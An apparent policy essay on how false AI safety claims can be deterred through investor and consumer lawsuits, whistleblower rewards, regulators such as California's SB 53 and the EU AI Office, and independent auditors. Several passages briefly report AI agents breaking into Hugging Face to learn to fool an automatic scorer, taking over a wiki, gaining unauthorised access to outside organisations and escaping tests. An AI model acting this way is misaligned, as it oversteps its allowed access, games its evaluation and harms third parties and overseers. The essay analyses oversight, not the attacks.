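Investors can punish a false disclosure by selling their shares, and shareholders' losses can far exceed a regulator's fine. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising more than $107 billion including private placements (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). At that value, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, almost 90 times the $200 million gain in the earlier example of a false safety claim.

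Ordinary shareholders can't easily replace the people in charge. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), and a separate trust can remove most of the board. Shareholders who object can therefore only sell their shares or sue.

Most such suits rely on Section 10(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act. Investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered, that it knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that they lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the documents a company files when it sells new shares, and it doesn't require investors to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A false safety claim in those documents is therefore riskier for the company than the same claim in a blog post.

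Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Seven concerned the development of AI, and most of the others concerned data centres or hardware. The 15 suits accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in market value that companies facing new suits lost when the alleged truth came out. These losses are not sums awarded by courts, and the figure doesn't separate false safety claims from other complaints, such as inflated sales forecasts.

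Courts have rejected some of these suits because the statements were too vague or concerned the future. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a case that a federal court in California dismissed against a software company that had promoted its AI features. The judge treated remarks such as "we feel good about our ability to compete" as optimism, and the law protected the company's forecasts because they came with warnings. Much of a safety framework could escape liability in the same way. A false test result would be harder to excuse because it is a statement about the present. AI-related suits filed between 2020 and 2023 were 30% to 50% less likely than other investor suits to be dismissed early, according to Mondaq's *Year In Review*.

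Investors care about the share price, and a false safety claim may keep it high as long as nobody discovers that the claim is false. When investors sue and win, the company usually pays, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost and the executives who made the claim bear little.

### Employees, and rewards for informing

Employees can see evidence that customers and investors cannot. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani reports that his message prompted discussion across the industry about the speed of AI development.

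Staff can also punish a company by refusing to work. In 2018, Google employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google said it would not renew the contract and then published principles ruling out AI for weapons, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts. The company dropped that pledge in 2025, so the staff had won a concession they could not enforce.

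An employee who speaks up can lose their job. California's SB 53 does not let members of the public sue a developer for non-compliance, but it lets certain employees sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that this protection covers people whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A marketing employee who knows that a published benchmark score is false would have to rely on other laws for protection.

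Protection from retaliation at best leaves an employee no worse off, but a reward can make the risk of reporting worthwhile. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, which is little compensation for someone who might never work at a leading developer again. The same share of the $600 million fine in the earlier example would be $180 million.

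The federal False Claims Act goes further by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf. A "false claim" here is a dishonest demand for government money. Courts can award three times the government's loss, and the person who sued normally receives between 15% and 30% of the proceeds. If a developer won a $200 million government contract by lying about its safeguards, and a court counted the whole price as a loss, the award would be $600 million and the person who sued would normally receive $90 million to $180 million. But the Act applies only to dealings that involve government money, so it would not cover a lie told to ordinary subscribers.

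### Too many suits, or too few

Economists have argued about rewarding private enforcers since 1974, when Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting them keep the fines they win. A company can tempt a salaried official to drop a case with a bribe much smaller than the fine, but an enforcer who would keep the whole fine has no reason to accept less.

William Landes and Richard Posner replied in 1975 that private enforcers would investigate too much. In the earlier example, where the authority never punished an honest developer, a $4 billion fine deterred a $200 million lie even if the authority caught only 5% of liars. A public agency could keep its budget small and catch no more than that. If whoever proved the lie kept the $4 billion, law firms would keep spending on investigations well beyond the 5% detection rate needed for deterrence. An agency can also overlook a harmless breach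 of a badly written rule, while a private enforcer has a financial reason to pursue it. Giving informants only a share of the fine reduces the problem, because the state can then keep the fine high and the reward modest.

Private enforcers can also investigate too little, as Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980, because they only take cases that pay. If proving a breach costs $2 million and the fine is $1 million, nobody will bring the case for the money, however dangerous the breach is. A public agency can run at a loss when preventing the harm is worth it.

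The same problem arises when a loss is spread across many people. Suppose the $200 million gain came from ten million subscribers who each overpaid by $20. None of them would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action gets around this by letting one subscriber sue on behalf of all of them. It helps much less when the false claim concerns a safeguard against biological weapons and nobody has yet defeated that safeguard, because most of the people in danger have not lost anything.

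Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits after an injury work better than safety rules imposed beforehand when companies understand the risks better than officials do. Lawsuits are also often cheaper to run, because courts become involved only after harm occurs. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company might not be sued because victims are scattered or the cause is hard to trace. AI developers know more than officials about their models, which favors lawsuits. But even a trillion-dollar company could not compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

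Private enforcement can also work against safety. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The alleged agreement consisted largely of public statements that the companies' leaders made on one day in support of a slowdown, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies should not control AI safety. The suit gives developers a reason to say less in public about coordinating on safety.

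### Evidence from California's data brokers

California privacy law is one example of what happens when individuals mostly cannot sue. Campaigners had planned a 2018 ballot measure that would have given people a broad right to sue over privacy violations. To keep it off the ballot, the technology industry accepted a law from the legislature that left almost all enforcement to the state and let people sue only after data breaches. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) examined how well data brokers comply with that law and a later one. Brokers trade personal information about people who are not their customers and so cannot punish them by taking their business elsewhere.

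The law requires each broker to publish yearly figures on people's requests, such as those to see or delete their data. The researchers read the websites of all 522 registered brokers before the July 2025 deadline and again at least 45 days after it. By then only 9% had published everything required, and 45% had published no figures. They also examined the request process at 250 brokers and weighted the results to represent the whole industry. They found that 43% did not give people a way to exercise every right and 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it, and that one broker made people solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

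Published figures were often unreliable too. When the researchers later compared 457 brokers' websites with the figures those brokers had given the state for the same year, only 27 matched exactly. Confusing reporting rules, which the researchers also criticise, may explain some of the differences.

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that California should let people sue brokers and combine their claims. Their evidence shows that compliance is poor, but not that private suits would improve it, because they had no comparison group of brokers open to such suits. The law fines brokers $200 a day for failing to register but sets no fine for failing to publish the figures, which may be why brokers ignored that duty. A state fine might have worked as well as a right to sue.

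### Hidden breaches, bystanders and captive customers

Critics object that users cannot punish a breach they don't know about. Supporters reply that a single journalist or employee can reveal a false claim to millions of customers and investors, who can then react. Reuters, for example, reported how long OpenAI's leadership had known about its agents' takeover of a German wiki. Lawsuits can uncover more after such a report, but usually only if the plaintiffs' allegations are specific enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. Without a leak, plaintiffs may not have enough detail to get that far.

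Another objection is that catastrophic risks fall largely on people who never bought the product and so have no subscription to cancel. These people can still sue if someone else's use of a model injures them. In September 2026, people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman, as Bond reported for NPR. They accuse the company's executives of putting its image ahead of public safety. But these suits came after the shooting, and victims of a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer could recover little by suing.

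Large customers have bargaining power that individuals lack, although critics point out that they may be too dependent on a model to leave. Without any new law, a bank or hospital chain can write a developer's safety claims into its contract, demand the right to inspect the evidence, and sue if the claims prove false. But if the two sides settle in private, other customers may never learn that the claims were false.

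## The case for public regulators

A regulator with the right powers can demand a developer's records without waiting for a leak, an accident or a suspicious document, which private parties usually need before they can act. This power is a large part of the case for public enforcement. Supporters also argue that only a state can set fines to match what a large company gains from a false claim, and that officials can act for people who never bought the product.

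The European Commission used its new power to demand records less than a month after gaining it. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers. By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more.

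Each information request from the AI Office must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The AI Office can request information without first persuading a judge, whereas private plaintiffs must first survive a motion to dismiss.

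Officials can also act before anyone has lost anything, which private plaintiffs under California's consumer law cannot do. For example, the state's attorney general can sue over a false statement about a safeguard against biological weapons even if nobody has attacked the safeguard.

### What the laws forbid

The main laws differ in which false statements they cover and what an official has to prove. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

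| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same exemption |
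| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission, and other breaches | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission | Usually no fine for a first deception; over $50,000 for each breach of a later order | No intent needed |
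| State deception laws | Deceptive business practices | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Varies; $2,500 per violation in California | Usually no intent needed |
| Securities law | Materially misleading statements to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | For serious fraud, about $1.2 million per violation or the amount gained, if larger | Intent or recklessness under some provisions, negligence under others |

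The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the American law aimed most directly at false safety disclosures. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

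Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. More general laws would usually apply to a developer that inflated its score on a coding benchmark or falsely called a chatbot suitable for teenagers.

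The good-faith exception covers a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still bring a penalty. OpenAI's mistaken first account of why its models attacked Hugging Face, which the company called preliminary, looks like the sort of statement the exception protects. In the deterrence condition, the exception lowers q, the chance of punishing an honest developer. It probably lowers p as well, because a dishonest developer can say it believed its claim, and most of the evidence about that is inside the company.

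SB 53 also makes some broken promises punishable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not, even if the developer intended to comply when it wrote the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that developers left most material changes unexplained, so an attorney general might start by checking for missing justifications. But the law lists ten topics that a framework must cover without setting the thresholds, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

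The penalty clause also covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although the law bars all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers could therefore make such statements without facing a penalty under this law.

New York's version copies the ban and the exception almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further than California by creating an office for this work inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for the office, which can write detailed rules and consider requiring further disclosures. Each large developer must also file a statement naming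 its owners and a contact for officials, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day for leaving false information in that statement uncorrected. The attorney general still has to go to court to punish a false claim about safety itself.

European law is stricter about what developers tell officials than about what they tell the public. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the text as amended to July 2026, lets the Commission fine a developer that, when asked for information, intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The clause covers omissions, since they make an answer incomplete. It doesn't cover a false sentence in a blog post, but the Commission could ask the developer about the same subject and punish a false answer. The post might also breach another duty in the AI Act or national consumer law. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose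 models began on schedule, although recent amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue deceptive safety claims in almost any industry under section 5 of the FTC Act. It can also pursue unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. According to Gillis and colleagues, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury (which can include a risk to health or safety), consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm. Releasing a model without a basic safeguard might therefore be unfair even if the developer told the truth about the missing safeguard.

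Section 5 is weak on penalties because the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. Instead, the agency obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled out the method the agency had mainly used to recover consumers' money in court. State attorneys general are often better placed because the typical state law lets them seek both civil penalties and restitution.

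Securities regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about AI that attract investors' money. Securities fraud rules also apply to claims about safety if a reasonable investor would care about them. Unlike private plaintiffs, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't have to show that any investor lost money, and for some offences it needs to prove only negligence. It can also make a company surrender what it gained. The rules cover private sales of shares too, including those by developers that aren't listed on a stock exchange.

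### What a developer must report after an incident

Laws against false statements do little about a developer that says nothing after an accident. California and the EU therefore require incident reports, but define incidents differently.

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
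- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report form covers the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it does not have to cover what went wrong or what the developer has done about it.

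Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment.

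The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

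If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, and nobody had yet come to harm, a developer that had signed the code would have five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft, even though the thieves could go on using the model for years. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

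The attack on Hugging Face also fits California's definition poorly. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception. METR and Redwood concluded that the models broke in to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, but it is debatable whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls. The attack looks much more like a reportable cybersecurity breach under the European code.

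But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin mentions lawyers who argue that this exemption puts testing out of reach. If they are right, the Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the Commission's first safety requests, because the agents escaped during tests. Act legal says the code's reporting obligations apply throughout a model's life, so a signatory might have promised to report something that the Act does not require it to report. In its requests, the Commission asks whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, which suggests that it thinks the Act does cover testing.

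SB 53 has no such general exemption for testing. It covers risks from development and internal use, and it requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Another gap is that the deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes months to notice what its agents did can report months after the incident without breaking the rule. The European code likewise counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York gives developers only 72 hours, counted from when they conclude that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a conclusion, but the 72 hours still don't start if a developer never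 checks its logs and so never learns of the incident.

The reporting rules also leave out most near misses. The European code's glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code's deadlines apply only to serious incidents. If an agent reached a hospital's network but stopped before changing anything, the event might therefore go unreported, though officials could learn nearly as much from it as from an attack that did damage.

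Developers have had limited official guidance on these questions. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents covered high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission issued a separate reporting template for the most capable models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

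Customers will see little of what developers report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual totals. Secrecy encourages developers to be candid, but it also prevents customers from comparing a company's public account of an incident with its report to the state. Only officials can make that comparison, and SB 53 lets them share reports with other government bodies.

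### How the fines compare with revenue

The developer in the earlier example has a turnover of $20 billion and would gain $200 million from a false safety claim. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of that turnover, or about 26 minutes of revenue. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is about 80 minutes of revenue, and the European maximum of $600 million is about eleven days. Only the European fine could deter the false claim on its own, and only with the one-third gap between p and q calculated earlier.

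Both state laws originally had higher penalties. California's maximum was once $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original amounts would not have been enough either, since even $30 million is 0.15% of the example developer's turnover.

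Supporters of the state laws reply that the maximum applies to each violation, and one document may contain many. Neither law explains how to count them. Even if a court counted every false statement separately, the attorney general would need to prove 200 violations for the penalties to match the developer's gain if detection were certain, and 600 if the chance of detection were one in three. A daily penalty would help more. A draft federal bill from June would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, the fine for a single breach that lasted 600 days could equal the European maximum.

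California's general consumer law might bring a larger fine than SB 53, despite its limit of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation, a developer whose claim deceived 240,000 Californians could be fined up to $600 million, though the court would decide how much of that to impose. SB 53 leaves such remedies in place. They suit an advertisement or a public promise better than a technical report that few customers read.

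A percentage of turnover is an imperfect measure of gain, because a young developer may earn little from customers while it raises billions from investors. If its annual turnover were €500 million or less, the Commission could fine it at most €15 million under Article 101, however much investment a false safety claim had brought in. American securities law can tie the penalty more closely to the gain. If the SEC took back the $200 million and added a penalty of the same size, lying would cost $400 million whenever the SEC proved it, and a gap of one half would deter the example developer.

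The Commission can impose larger fines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In August it brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue. For the example developer that would be $1.2 billion, enough to deter the lie at a gap of one sixth. The Act's duties concern matters such as illegal content and the protection of minors, so they cover only some safety claims. But the Commission does impose large fines under the Act, including €550 million on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

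Even a small fine can harm a developer if the finding behind it becomes public. Customers who distrust a rival's accusation may believe a court, and investors can use the evidence in their own lawsuits. SB 53 depends heavily on these effects because its penalty is so low.

### Expertise, delay and political pressure

Critics doubt that officials understand advanced models well enough to catch a developer in a lie. Engineers who do can usually earn far more in industry, and the EU's AI Office has to supervise companies from start-ups to OpenAI. Financial Express reports that the EU has added 38 people to the office's staff, which is not many for that job. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. New York's arrangement should make it easier to pay for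 specialists, because the money comes from large developers and does not compete with spending on schools or roads.

How much expertise a regulator needs depends on the claim it is checking. Any competent investigator with the internal records can establish whether a company ran a test it claimed to have run, or whether a published score matches the one in its logs. Judging whether the test was good enough to rule out a dangerous ability is much harder, and developers disagree about it. So the objection that regulators lack expertise is weaker against punishing false statements than against having officials decide which models are safe.

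Informants can make up for some of the staff shortage by telling officials which documents to ask for. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations, and SB 53 protects certain employees who go to the attorney general.

Delay is a more serious problem. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect honest developers, but a developer that lied keeps its gain in the meantime. Suppose a fast-growing developer discounts future payments at 20% a year, so that it treats $120 due next year as equal to $100 today. A $600 million fine that arrives after three years then deters it only as much as an immediate fine of about $347 million, and the gap needed to stop the $200 million lie rises from 33% to 58%.

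Lawsuits by customers and investors take years too, and legislatures are slower still. New York passed its law in 2025 and will start enforcing it in 2027. By contrast, the AI Office sent its first requests in late August, three or four weeks after it gained its powers. A regulator that can ask questions quickly may deter some false claims long before it fines anyone, because a developer's staff know they may soon have to repeat them to an official under threat of a penalty.

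Regulators also depend on governments that may not want them to act. The Irish Times reports that Washington is pressing the EU over its fines on American technology companies. The Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI leaves much US enforcement to the states, where voters can change the enforcer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Each of these states has a deception law that its new attorney general could use against a false safety claim.

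### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could also end state enforcement through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

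The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force began work in January 2026, but other parts of the plan had stalled by the spring, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

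Nobody knows yet whether that legal theory works. Colorado's AI law was a main target, but the state replaced it in May before any court had ruled on suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

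Congress clearly could override state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. But its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but their majorities will be too small to override a presidential veto on their own.

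Even a federal minimum would leave room for dispute. A state might require faster reports but cover fewer incidents, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one.

Industry's main argument for a single national standard is that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this argument at a December debate. He cited laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can keep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

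The burden is clearer in Schruers's examples than in laws on safety disclosures. New York rewrote its law to match California's. The two laws have the same revenue threshold and nearly the same ban on false statements, and both exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's 15-day deadline. That could change if other states wrote their own definitions of an incident. California has barred its cities and counties from adding separate rules on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard.

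The effect of pre-emption on state powers depends on its wording. The White House's March proposal would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws against fraud and consumer deception, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A state attorney general could still sue a developer that lied about a safeguard, but the state would probably lose the power to require a safety framework, a system card or an incident report. Unless Congress required these disclosures itself, a developer with bad news could avoid the risk of punishment by publishing nothing.

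## The case for independent bodies

Supporters of independent bodies argue that checking a safety claim takes skill and inside access, and that neither users nor governments have enough of both. Someone has to attack the model's safeguards, read the test logs and question the engineers. Users can do little of this from outside. A government can demand the logs but may struggle to hire people who can interpret them. An independent body could pay competitive salaries, compare several developers' practices and revise its tests without waiting for a legislature.

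Such a body would still be needed if developers published more information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, argues that many safety details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. If AI developers did the same with safety auditors, outsiders could rely on the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

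### What each body could do

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor each year. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it in July 2026 requires the auditor to check compliance with a whole section of the law. That section includes a ban on false statements, similar to California's, so the audit should cover whether the developer told the truth as well as whether it kept its promises.

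The auditor signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the law expressly rules out private suits.

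The leading federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of checker. Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to hire a yearly auditor to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the developer's protections are good enough. This verifier could fail a developer that passed its compliance audit by promising very little.

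The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell them. It could refer breaches of the verification rules to federal and state attorneys general. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

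The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this arrangement draws on specialists' expertise while the government sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. Some in the industry dislike it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

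The bill has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewrite by his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

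The bill's licensing system resembles an earlier proposal by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private firms. These private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving the outcomes, and the competition would attract money and talent. Unlike in self-regulation, the AI companies would not choose the goals. A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), acknowledges that the approach won't work in all circumstances.

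Catastrophic risk may be one of the harder cases for private regulation, because a government learns slowly which regulators are good. Suppose a strict regulator keeps its client's yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, while a lax one lets it reach 1%. After five years, the lax regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the strict one 99.5%. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring officials to examine a verifier's methods before licensing it. Officials must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier gave a proper warning that the developer ignored. Revocation matters a great deal because the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

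Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding, so Google DeepMind would help fund the body that tested its models. Fortune (2026) reported within a week that support for the idea was growing.

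The table compares the powers of the three bodies.

| Body | Who publishes its findings | What it certifies | Can it block a release? | Can it fine? | Can it refer a case to the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | The developer, with redactions | Compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and disclosures | No | No | No stated power, but the attorney general receives the redacted report |
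| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, with redactions | Adequate protection against catastrophic risk | No, but it can prompt the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model | No | Yes |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | That a model has passed its tests | Eventually | Not specified | Not specified |

FINRA itself can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, but Hassabis's essay mentions neither fines nor false claims. In a regulatory market, a private regulator's powers would depend on its licence and on its contracts with the companies it oversees.

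### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. The reviewer starts by listing every commitment in the framework. Many are too vague to test, so the developer or a contractor can translate them into controls, which are specific practices that either exist or don't. For example, a framework might commit the developer to keeping its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter.

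The reviewer then looks for evidence that the controls exist and work. Homewood and colleagues divide it into four kinds:

- *Structural*: organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, which show how the company means to govern safety.
- *Procedural*: internal reports, approval emails and process documents, which show whether it has put those intentions into practice.
- *Operational*: staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
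- *Technical*: test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the model.

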